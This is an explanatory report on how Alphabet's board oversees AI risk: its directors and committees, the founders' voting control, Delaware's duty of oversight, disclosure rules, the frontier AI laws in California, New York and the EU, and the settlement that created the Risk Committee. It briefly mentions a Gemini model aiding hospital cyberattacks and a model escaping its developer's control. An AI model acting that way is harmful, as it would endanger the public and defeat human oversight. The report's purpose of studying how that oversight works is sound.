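# How Alphabet's board of directors oversees AI risk

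## Who sits on Alphabet's board and what a board does

Alphabet Inc. is the American company that owns Google. It also owns Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini AI models, and smaller businesses such as Waymo (driverless taxis) and Isomorphic Labs (drug discovery). Its board has ten directors, who answer to shareholders for how the company handles risk. Alphabet's AI is now a large source of that risk. The company could face lawsuits, fines, a damaged reputation, and data centres that never earn back their cost. Its AI could also harm other people, for instance if a model gives an attacker substantial help in breaking into computer networks.

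### Directors and managers

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors. The directors choose a chief executive, who runs the business with a team of managers. Managers decide what to build, whom to hire and when to release a product. Directors supervise by questioning the strategy, judging the chief executive's performance and, if necessary, choosing a replacement.

Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, require the board to oversee management so that the company operates "in an effective, efficient and ethical manner" and produces value for its shareholders. The board also selects its own chair and is responsible for overseeing risk. Directors may speak to any manager or employee they need, and they may hire outside experts at the company's expense without asking management first. The board describes the guidelines as a flexible framework and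 not a set of binding legal obligations, which come from company law instead.

Alphabet's directors serve part-time. The board met eight times in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), and several directors have demanding jobs elsewhere. Robin Washington, who sits on three of the board's committees, is also president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. Part-time directors know mostly what managers tell them. Alphabet relies on reports from management, including a yearly company-wide risk assessment, to bring critical risks to the board's attention. Directors can partly make up for this by calling in an employee or an outside expert, but they have to suspect a problem first. The independent directors also meet without Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, or any other manager at each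 regular board meeting.

### The documents an outsider can read

Alphabet expects its directors to keep their deliberations confidential, and American companies do not normally publish board minutes, so outsiders have to rely on a few formal documents.

A **committee** is a smaller group of directors to which the board delegates part of its work. Its **charter** is the document in which the board sets out what the committee must and may do. For example, the charter on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page defines the committee's purpose as helping the board oversee many of the company's risks.

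Alphabet sends shareholders a **proxy statement** before each annual meeting. It describes the directors, their committees and their pay, and lists the matters for a vote. Shareholders can submit their own proposals, and the board prints a reply to each, called an opposing statement when the board is against the proposal. Ten of the fourteen matters on the 2026 ballot came from shareholders, and one of those ten concerned the board's oversight of AI. The board recommended voting against all ten.

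Alphabet files an annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of securities markets. The 2025 report covers the business, the risks that could hurt it, its legal proceedings and its audited accounts. It refers readers to the proxy statement for information on directors and corporate governance, so the proxy statement is the main public source on the board.

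A charter is good evidence of what the board has assigned to a committee, but it is no evidence that the committee has done the work. The proxy statement and the annual report give the company's own account of what happens. Checking that account requires sources outside the company, such as court records, a regulator's findings or independent reporting.

### The ten directors

All ten directors stood for re-election at the annual meeting on 5 June 2026. Alphabet's *Board & Governance* page still listed the same ten in late July, and no report of a later change has surfaced. The posts and committee seats below are as of April 2026. Years before 2015 refer to service on the board of Google, the listed company until Alphabet became its parent.

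| Director | Main post | Joined | Independent | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Co-founder of Google | 1998 | No | Executive (chair) |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google | 1998 | No | Executive |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Alphabet and Google | 2017 | No | Executive |
| John L. Hennessy (chair of the board) | Professor and former president, Stanford University | 2004 | Yes | Governance (chair) |
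| Frances H. Arnold | Professor, California Institute of Technology | 2019 | Yes | Governance |
| R. Martin Chávez | Partner and vice chairman, Sixth Street (asset management) | 2022 | Yes | Audit; Risk |
| L. John Doerr | Chair, Kleiner Perkins (venture capital) | 1999 | Yes | Compensation |
| Roger W. Ferguson Jr. | Chief investment officer, Red Cell Partners (venture capital) | 2016 | Yes | Audit (chair); Risk (chair) |
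| K. Ram Shriram | Managing partner, Sherpalo Ventures (start-up investment) | 1998 | Yes | Compensation |
| Robin L. Washington | President and chief operating and financial officer, Salesforce | 2019 | Yes | Compensation (chair); Audit; Risk |

A director is independent if they have no ties to the company that the stock exchange's rules treat as disqualifying. Alphabet is listed on Nasdaq, which requires a majority of directors to be independent. Seven of Alphabet's ten directors are independent, and the other three are its two founders and its chief executive.

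The tests for independence are narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, so a director can pass them and still have ties to the company. Doerr's firm, Kleiner Perkins, manages funds that have backed private companies alongside Alphabet's investment arms. Those funds also put about $120 million into Waymo in a recent funding round. Alphabet discloses these dealings and states that Doerr has no material interest in them. The board considered them when it judged Doerr independent, which may well be the right call under the rules.

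Most of the independent directors have also served for a long time. Shriram joined in 1998 and Doerr in 1999, and the average tenure for the seven is about fifteen years. The board has declined to set term limits, arguing that directors contribute more as they come to know the company. The common objection is that long-serving supervisors grow close to the people they supervise, which can happen even to a director whose contribution improves with time.

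Hennessy has chaired the board since January 2018. Under Alphabet's guidelines, the chair may not be a current employee or someone the company employed in the previous three years, unless two-thirds of the disinterested directors approve. The board considers its chair best placed to draw up agendas, so Hennessy has considerable influence over how often the directors discuss AI and for how long.

### The five standing committees

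The board has five standing, or permanent, committees. It appoints their members and can remove them at any time. Any director may attend any committee's meetings. In the table, "Risk Committee" is short for the Risk and Compliance Committee, "Compensation Committee" for the Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee, and "Governance Committee" for the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee.

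| Committee | Main business | Members (chair first) | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Financial reporting, financial risk, operations and infrastructure | Ferguson, Chávez, Washington | 13 |
| Risk | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance | Ferguson, Chávez, Washington | 1 |
| Compensation | Pay, leadership development, workplace matters | Washington, Doerr, Shriram | 5 |
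| Governance | Choice of directors, board effectiveness, shareholder proposals | Hennessy, Arnold | 4 |
| Executive | Certain high-level business and strategic matters | Page, Brin, Pichai | 0 |

None of the five committees is an AI committee. The closest to one is the Risk Committee, which the board created in October 2025 when it divided up the work of the former Audit and Compliance Committee. It met only once in 2025 because it started so late in the year. The Audit Committee and the Risk Committee have the same three members and the same chair, according to the proxy statement and Alphabet's *Audit Committee* and Risk Committee pages. The change gave legal and operational risks their own charter and meeting but added no new directors to oversee them.

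The 28 January 2026 version of Alphabet's guidelines still lists four standing committees and omits the Risk Committee, which was created three months earlier. This is probably a drafting oversight, but it is a good reason to check any description of the board, including the company's own, against a second document.

### Who controls the votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none on the matters at the annual meeting. Investors can buy Class A and Class C shares on the stock exchange, but not Class B shares, most of which the two founders hold.

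On 6 April 2026, Alphabet had about 5.82 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and about 836 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, for a total of about 14.2 billion votes. Page held 389 million Class B shares, which gave him 27.4% of the vote, and Brin held 359 million, which gave him 25.3%. Together they had 52.7% of the vote, though their Class B shares made up only about 6% of all Alphabet shares, including Class C. BlackRock, the only outside investor in Alphabet's table of large holders, had 2.5% of the vote.

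Every director faces election each year and needs a majority of the votes at the meeting, so Page and Brin can decide who sits on the board if they vote together. Together they can also defeat any shareholder proposal. The independent directors therefore supervise a company whose controlling owners are also directors and could replace them in an open disagreement over AI.

The board opposed a 2026 proposal for equal voting rights, arguing that the share structure had brought stability and the strategic flexibility to compete, and that the board's independent leadership keeps management accountable. The first argument has some merit, because founders who cannot lose a vote are free to accept a costly delay for the sake of safety. But they are also free to refuse one, and the independent directors could not outvote them at a shareholders' meeting.

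### From Gemini's builders to the full board

Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, changed its leadership in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, stepped down as its chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change to staff and the public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026) quotes Hassabis on wanting to hand over "day-to-day operational responsibilities" and concentrate on the big picture.

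Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs its daily operations as senior vice president and oversees the development of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In outline, Gemini's researchers and engineers report up to Kavukcuoglu, he reports to Pichai, and Pichai reports to the full board, all ten directors acting together.

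Hassabis's new post as chair of Google DeepMind puts him at the head of a unit inside Alphabet but does not give him a seat on Alphabet's board. Neither he nor Kavukcuoglu is a director. They were also not among the five executive officers listed in the April 2026 proxy statement. Executive officers are senior managers whom the board appoints and can dismiss. The list included Pichai and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, whose teams handle responsible AI development as well as legal, risk and compliance matters. Walker's teams are a second possible route through which news of an AI problem could travel upwards.

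Pichai heads Alphabet's management and is also one of its ten directors, so the board has a member who knows the Gemini programme at first hand. The main line of reporting to the other nine directors also runs through him, although they are supposed to judge his performance.

In its accounts, Alphabet also reports the central development of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) under "Alphabet-level activities" rather than under Google's two business segments. This accounting category doesn't prove anything about what directors discuss, but it makes it hard to treat frontier models as a matter for one subsidiary that need not concern the parent's board.

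### The questions to ask

Judging how well the board oversees AI risk requires answering seven questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What does the law require? Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so the courts of that state decide how much attention its directors owe to a serious risk.
2. Which committee, if any, has the job of watching the risks of AI?
3. What has the company disclosed about the briefings on AI that its directors receive?
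4. Do the directors know enough about the technology to challenge what managers tell them?
5. When Google DeepMind finds that a new model may be dangerous, does the decision about what to do reach the board, or even the news of it?
6. Have other AI developers given their boards a stronger role?
7. What changes have Alphabet's shareholders asked for, and how did the holders other than the founders vote?

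## What the law requires of a board that oversees AI

No American statute sets out how a board must oversee AI. Alphabet's directors have a general duty to watch for serious risks, a duty Delaware judges have developed case by case. Federal rules also require the company to describe how its board handles risk. Recent rules for developers of frontier models in California, New York and the European Union cover safety testing at length but contain very little about directors.

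### The duty of oversight

The law of the state where an American company is incorporated sets its directors' duties. Alphabet has its headquarters in California but is incorporated in Delaware. Although a few large companies, including Tesla, have reincorporated elsewhere in recent years, Alphabet was still a Delaware corporation in the spring of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter.

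Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and to respond to those reports. Lawyers call a suit for breaching this duty a Caremark claim, after Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that directors must try to make sure information about such problems reaches them. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Commentaries such as *Duty of Oversight* (2026) still open with that remark.

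The Delaware Supreme Court turned Allen's reasoning into a test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They fail altogether to set up a reporting system.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags (warning signs of serious trouble).

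Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. This is what bad faith means here, and carelessness is not enough. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to the board, even though the programme had missed the transactions.

The court classed the breach as disloyalty, so directors can be personally liable for damages. Delaware law lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

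Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Alphabet settled such a suit in 2025. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so the victims of a cyberattack that used Gemini could not sue Alphabet's directors under it, and the harm to those victims would count only if the attack had also hurt Alphabet.

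### Ice cream and aeroplanes

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, gave the duty more force. A listeria outbreak in the company's products made many people ill and killed three (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). After a lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

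Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no procedure for regular reports on food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. Managers were free to decide whether to raise food safety with the board. The directors argued that the company nominally complied with food regulations and that managers briefed them on general operations. The court rejected both defences, as Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) explains. If general briefings were enough, any board would meet its duty of oversight, because managers at any company mention some operational matter at every board meeting.

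The court required only that directors "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable board-level oversight system, in a passage highlighted by Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight* (2019). The effort must cover whatever is "mission critical" to the business. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety plainly qualified. Alphabet sells advertising, cloud computing and much else besides AI, so its lawyers could argue that no single AI hazard is mission critical.

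That argument is weaker after the first Boeing case. Boeing builds military aircraft and satellites as well as airliners, and the Court of Chancery still treated the safety of its airliners as mission critical. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the shareholders' suit to proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the suit plausibly alleged both kinds of breach by claiming that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second.

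Boeing settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. No court found the directors of Blue Bell or Boeing liable. Both rulings came at an early stage, when the judge assumes the shareholders' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach.

Board records can decide a case at that stage. Shareholders with a proper purpose may inspect some company records before they sue. Since Delaware amended its law in 2025, those have mostly been formal board materials, such as minutes and the papers directors received. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights Zurn's view that if evidence that would help the directors is missing from those records, a court may infer that it "does not exist". If Alphabet's minutes never mentioned a dangerous capability in Gemini, a judge could conclude that the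 directors never discussed it.

Courts also judge for themselves whether directors are independent. In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of one Blue Bell director because he had worked at the company for decades and had close ties to the family that ran it. Independence matters because shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf usually have to show that at least half the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. Even if Alphabet's long-serving directors pass Nasdaq's tests, a court could still find that they are not independent of its founders.

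### What protects a board

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an airliner above Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. They listed "dozens of alleged red flags", but this time the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, finding on 13 August 2026 that the board had robust ways of receiving reports and had used its business judgment, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

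Wachtell Lipton (2026) points out that Boeing overhauled its safety oversight after the two 737 MAX crashes and created a board committee for it. A door plug later blew out of one of its planes anyway. A committee that receives regular reports does much to protect directors from liability, but it is much weaker evidence that the product is safe.

Claims that directors ignored red flags can still succeed. Early in 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let shareholders of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, pursue claims against certain directors and officers over their response to reports of sexual misconduct at work. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) calls the decision precedent-setting. The decision shows that the duty of oversight extends beyond defective products.

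The duty of oversight does not cover every bad outcome. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on securities backed by risky mortgages, and its shareholders accused the directors of missing the signs of a collapsing market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims in 2009. It reasoned that directors must watch for illegal conduct, but that the duty does not make them liable for misjudging a business risk. Shareholders invest partly so that a company will take such risks, and judges have no special skill in deciding with hindsight which ones were sensible. Under the **business judgment rule**, Delaware courts leave an informed decision alone if directors made it in good faith and had no conflict of interest.

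Directors get no such protection when they break the law. Robert Rhee, in an October 2026 essay on Columbia Law School's *duty of oversight* page, counts knowingly breaking the law as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight. Directors may not approve a crime even if the profit would be larger than the fine.

A dangerous AI capability does not fit neatly into either category, because releasing a model that has it may be legal and still put lives at risk. Ice cream and airliners were closely regulated, so the judges in those cases could point to safety rules that the boards should have been monitoring, but far fewer such rules exist for AI.

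### How the duty might apply to AI

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). No later ruling has surfaced. In July 2025 a trial opened in which Meta shareholders claimed $8 billion from directors and officers over the company's handling of its users' privacy. The trial might have shown how the duty of oversight works at a large technology company, but the parties settled the next day.

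Some lawyers think the existing cases already cover AI. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, argues that a decision to build or deploy AI is enough to trigger the duty. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that scattered checks by operating teams are not enough, and that directors need a view of AI risk across the whole company. Law firms have some reason to stress the danger because they sell advice to worried boards. Still, Akin Gump's point follows fairly directly from *Marchand*, where managers knew about the listeria and the board did not.

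Suppose Google DeepMind's tests show that a new Gemini model can substantially help attackers break into computer networks. The company releases it, criminals use it to shut down hospitals, and Alphabet faces lawsuits and loses customers. Whether its directors are liable would depend on what they knew and did.

| What happened at board level | Likely result for the directors | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
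| Nothing existed to bring such test results to the board | The claim could well proceed | *Marchand* (2019) |
| Directors learned of the results and knowingly did nothing | The claim could well proceed, and would be at its strongest | Boeing (2021) |
| A working system existed, but managers held the results back | Probable dismissal | *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) |
| Directors questioned managers and approved the release with safeguards, which then failed | Probable dismissal | Boeing (2026) |

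Alphabet has a Risk Committee and a yearly company-wide risk assessment, so shareholders would struggle to show that it had no reporting system. They would have to argue that the system left out AI hazards, much as Blue Bell's board heard about operations but not about listeria. If managers had withheld the results from the board, shareholders might sue the managers instead, because the Court of Chancery held in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that a company's officers also owe a duty of oversight.

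If no law forbade the release, even directors who saw the results and did nothing could defend the release as a business judgment about an uncertain risk, perhaps adding that rivals already offered similar models. That defence would probably be weak if they had known that people were likely to die, but no court has tested it.

If Alphabet built data centres for AI customers who never arrived and wrote off tens of billions of dollars, its situation would be close to Citigroup's. A shareholder claim against the directors would very probably fail, even if shareholders showed that the directors had read analysts' warnings of a glut. Lying about the investment could create liability, but under the law of fraud, which does not depend on how well the board supervised anyone. In a 2026 fraud case, McCormick refused to treat false claims about an AI product's abilities as mere sales talk, according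 to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

Delaware law therefore sets a low minimum. A board can meet it and still oversee AI badly, because a sincere but clumsy effort is normally enough.

### What Alphabet has to disclose

Federal securities rules require Alphabet to tell shareholders about its board's role in overseeing risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2009) adopted this requirement after the financial crisis as Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K, which governs the non-financial parts of company filings.

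Item 407(h) is one paragraph long and mostly concerns the board's leadership, such as whether the chief executive also chairs the board. It also requires a company to disclose "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight" of the business, for example by describing how the board carries out that role. The company must also disclose any effect this has on the board's leadership structure (eCFR, *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, as of August 2026). The rule does not mention AI or any other particular risk, and it does not require a company to disclose how often directors are briefed, who briefs them or what they decide.

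Item 407 is more specific about meetings and committees. A company must disclose how many times its board met in the past year and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of their board and committee meetings. It must also list the members of its audit, nominating and compensation committees and say how many times each committee met. This requirement doesn't cover risk committees, but Alphabet's proxy statement gives the members and meeting count of its Risk Committee anyway.

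In 2022, the SEC's staff sent companies at least 36 letters asking for a fuller account of the board's role in risk oversight, according to Orrick's *Comment Letter Trend* (2023). Thousands of companies file proxy statements, so few received such a letter, and a letter to one company does not change the rule for the others.

Alphabet could probably comply with Item 407(h) without using the word "AI", so the absence of AI from a proxy statement is poor evidence that the board ignored AI. Anything the company does disclose is stronger evidence, because federal law prohibits materially misleading proxy statements.

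### Rules written for AI developers

Three newer sets of rules deal directly with frontier models. California has *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York has the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended with lawmakers in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* provides its part on the most advanced models in English.

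| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; Google has signed |
| Wording on governance | "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" | The same words | Oversight by "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function", or by a suitable independent body |
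| Who must comply | The developer | The developer | The company that signed |

**California and New York.** Both state laws apply their main duties only to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Alphabet's revenue is far higher than that, so whether the laws apply depends on how much computing Alphabet used to train Gemini.

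A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing **catastrophic risk**. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but neither law requires those practices to include the board, so a developer could comply by publishing a framework that gives every decision to a committee of managers.

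SB 53 mentions directors once. A large frontier developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must share those reports and its responses with its "officers and directors" at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. Of the three texts, SB 53 provides the most direct legal route by which staff could get a warning to the board without a manager's permission.

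The reports may not reach Alphabet's board, however. They go to the directors of the developer, which is whoever trained the model. If that is Google, the law does not clearly require anyone to send the reports to its parent, Alphabet. Google is a limited liability company, which need not have directors. SB 53's term "affiliate" covers parent companies, but the law uses it only in the revenue test. Alphabet could voluntarily pass the reports to its own directors, or a court might decide that Alphabet counts as the developer.

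The RAISE Act has no matching provision in its sections on transparency and incident reporting. Its one reference to a developer's "ultimate parent" is about disclosing who owns the company. But it sets a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents (72 hours, compared with 15 days in California) and higher penalties for repeat violations (up to $3 million each, compared with $1 million).

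Congress may yet replace both laws. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The EU code comes closest to describing a board's job. According to the European Commission, companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign the code must still meet the Act's obligations in some other way. The experts who led the drafting named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of the models covered.

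Signatories to the code promise to divide responsibility for severe, large-scale risks among four roles: overseeing the whole process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The code presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things, it gives the oversight role to a board-level committee, such as a risk or audit committee. At least one executive who is not in charge of research or products must also monitor the risks, which rules out Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Gemini's development.

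The presumption is a safe harbour, meaning that a company that follows it can expect to satisfy the regulator, though other arrangements may also be acceptable. Google signed the code, not Alphabet, so the code does not oblige Alphabet's board to do anything. Alphabet's Risk Committee could probably take on the oversight role for Google, as could a separate council if it were independent enough.

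Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they allocate these responsibilities and how they decided to go ahead with each model. The Office receives these documents essentially unredacted, while the public gets at most a summary. European officials may therefore know more than Alphabet's shareholders about who approves a Gemini release.

None of these texts clearly binds Alphabet's board, but the state laws could still affect what its directors owe under Delaware law. Google DeepMind published its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework, before any state required one. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. The penalty of up to $1 million is trivial for a company of Alphabet's size. But directors who learned of such a breach and still let a model's release go ahead would find it much harder to defend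 the decision as a business judgment, because Delaware does not let directors knowingly choose to break the law.

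## Finding which committee answers for AI risk

No committee of Alphabet's board is assigned AI in its charter. A reader has to work out which one would answer for a particular AI problem by fitting the problem into broad categories such as "legal", "operational" or "reputational" risk. A charter states the committee's purpose, then lists its duties, and may also limit them. The Risk Committee's charter contains one such limit that matters a great deal for AI.

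### The old committee's list of risks

In 2020 Alphabet's board expanded the responsibilities of its Audit Committee, which already oversaw data privacy and security, and renamed it the Audit and Compliance Committee. The new responsibilities included competition, civil and human rights, and sustainability, according to Alphabet (2021). *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee*, a shareholder proposal from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023), quotes the committee's full list of ten risks: financial, operational, legal, regulatory, compliance, competition, reputational, sustainability, data privacy and security, and civil and human rights.

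AI was not on the list, but several entries could have covered an AI problem. For example, if a Google face-recognition product had misidentified Black people far more often than white people, that would have been a civil rights matter for the committee, even if the product broke no law and nobody had complained. Some shareholders thought this was too indirect, and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) argued that AI was important enough to be named.

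### The lawsuit behind the Risk Committee

The committee kept this list until October 2025, when a lawsuit about competition law led the board to divide the committee's work. Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for Bucks County employees, had brought a derivative suit against Alphabet's directors in December 2021. They claimed the directors had breached their duties by failing for over a decade to deal with Google's antitrust problems. The directors denied wrongdoing.

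The funds' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, had read Alphabet's board minutes. At a hearing on 8 July 2025, he said the board took note of some warnings but changed nothing (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). Other risky decisions, according to him, never reached the board because product teams made them and saw only that they were good business. This is one side's account and no court ruled on it, but a decision to release an AI model could go wrong in either way.

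The two sides settled, and Judge Rita Lin gave final approval on 30 September 2025, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Alphabet must spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years. At the July hearing, Lin concluded that the new board committee mattered more than the money, because Alphabet would probably have spent well over that amount anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that she entered judgment on 22 October. Alphabet's board adopted the two new charters the same day.

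Alphabet has given two different explanations of why the Risk Committee exists. Its lawyer, Boris Feldman, told Lin that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that the company would probably not have agreed to it otherwise. The mediator recalled that the two sides had argued about it for over a year, according to the *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), filed by the funds' law firm, Scott+Scott. In his letter to shareholders in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement, board chair John Hennessy presents the committee as a sign of the board's commitment to oversight. He connects the charter changes with the board's work on generative AI and does not mention the lawsuit.

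Feldman had a reason to credit the lawsuit, because he needed to persuade the judge that the settlement had achieved something. Still, the long negotiation supports his account. The board may now use the committee for AI, as Hennessy's letter suggests, but it created the committee to settle a case about competition law.

### What the settlement requires

The terms on committees and reporting lines are in Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025):

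- **Board committees.** The board had to take certain regulatory and compliance matters out of the old committee's charter, rename it the Audit Committee, and create the Risk Committee to oversee those matters.
- **Senior managers.** Alphabet must maintain a Trust & Compliance Council to help the Risk Committee monitor compliance at Google and its subsidiaries. Its members must include several senior vice presidents who report directly to the chief executive, and it must meet at least quarterly.
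- **The next level down.** A steering committee of vice presidents must meet at least six times a year and pass problems up to the council.
- **Follow-up.** The Risk Committee must receive a progress report within 18 months of final approval, which means by spring 2027.

These terms last for at least four years, until autumn 2029. The board may change the terms about its own committees earlier if it decides in good faith that they harm the company. To do so, it must take outside legal advice, record its reasons and give the funds' lawyers at least 30 days' notice. After the four years, the settlement no longer prevents the board from abolishing the Risk Committee.

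The settlement terms don't mention AI, which comes up only in the arguments for approving them. In its motion, Scott+Scott warned that Google could use its market power to favour its own AI products, and the funds' governance expert, Evan Epstein, expected new AI laws to make compliance harder. Feldman told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that most of the $500 million might go to "AI regulation in Europe". All three treated AI as a source of legal trouble for Alphabet, and none discussed the possibility that a model could itself be dangerous.

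The council could still report an AI problem to the Risk Committee. Kent Walker, one of its co-chairs, also oversees the teams for responsible AI development, and the council is supposed to discuss any risk the company rates high or critical. But it exists to monitor compliance, so an AI hazard that breaks no rule could easily stay off its agenda. The Risk Committee's charter also allows managers in charge of risk and compliance to contact the committee directly at any time.

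Better reporting does not help if directors are unwilling to act on the reports. Lin (2025) raised this in June, when she asked how notifying the board of red flags would address the complaint's main concern. At the hearing she described that concern as a board allegedly "captured by insiders". She decided that the committee would help somewhat, and said it was hard to imagine a reform that would tackle the problem directly.

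### The two charters side by side

The table compares the old committee's list with the current wording of Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* and the Risk Committee charter published by Alphabet.

| Subject | Old committee, as of 2023 | Audit Committee | Risk Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | Named | Named | Not named |
| Operations | Named | Named, with infrastructure | Named |
| Law, regulation and compliance | Named | Mainly accounting and disclosure | Named |
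| Reputation | Named | Not named | Named |
| Policy | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Competition | Named | Not named | Not named, but a legal risk |
| Data privacy and security | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Civil and human rights | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Sustainability | Named | Not named | Not named |
| AI | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Both committees have some responsibility for operations. The Audit Committee's charter covers "operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity", while the Risk Committee's covers "operational risks" without further explanation. Both charters would cover a fault that took Gemini offline for a week.

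The Audit Committee's charter also describes its purpose more broadly than its duties. The purpose still includes reviewing Alphabet's "major risk exposures" with management, and an AI risk could be one of those, but the detailed duty on risk covers only financial matters, operations and infrastructure. That duty is probably the better guide to what the committee does, since the board rewrote the charter to move other risks elsewhere.

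The Risk Committee may investigate any matter it considers necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. It may also hire its own consultants, so it could have a specialist review Google DeepMind's safety tests.

The committee has more discretion over its routine duties. It must "periodically" review the main risks and what managers are doing about them. It receives reports from management "as necessary or appropriate", and reports to the full board on the same basis or when the board asks. The charter does not specify any reports managers must deliver or events they must bring to the committee.

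The Audit Committee's chair must meet the head of internal audit at least once a quarter. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise concerns about accounting or auditing anonymously, and all relevant complaints must reach it. The Risk Committee's charter has no equivalent requirements, so an engineer who thinks a safety test was rigged has no guaranteed anonymous route to a board committee under either charter. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires may not fill this gap, because its reports could stop at Google without reaching Alphabet's board.

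### The loss of civil and human rights

The committees' lists no longer include civil and human rights, data privacy or sustainability. The settlement required the board to remove some regulatory and compliance matters from the old charter, which may have included these subjects, but it did not prevent the board from naming them in the new Risk Committee charter.

There may be an innocent explanation, since a short list of broad categories is easier to maintain than a long list of topics, and most serious violations of people's rights would also be legal or reputational risks. The Risk Committee's charter also lets the board or the committee add other topics.

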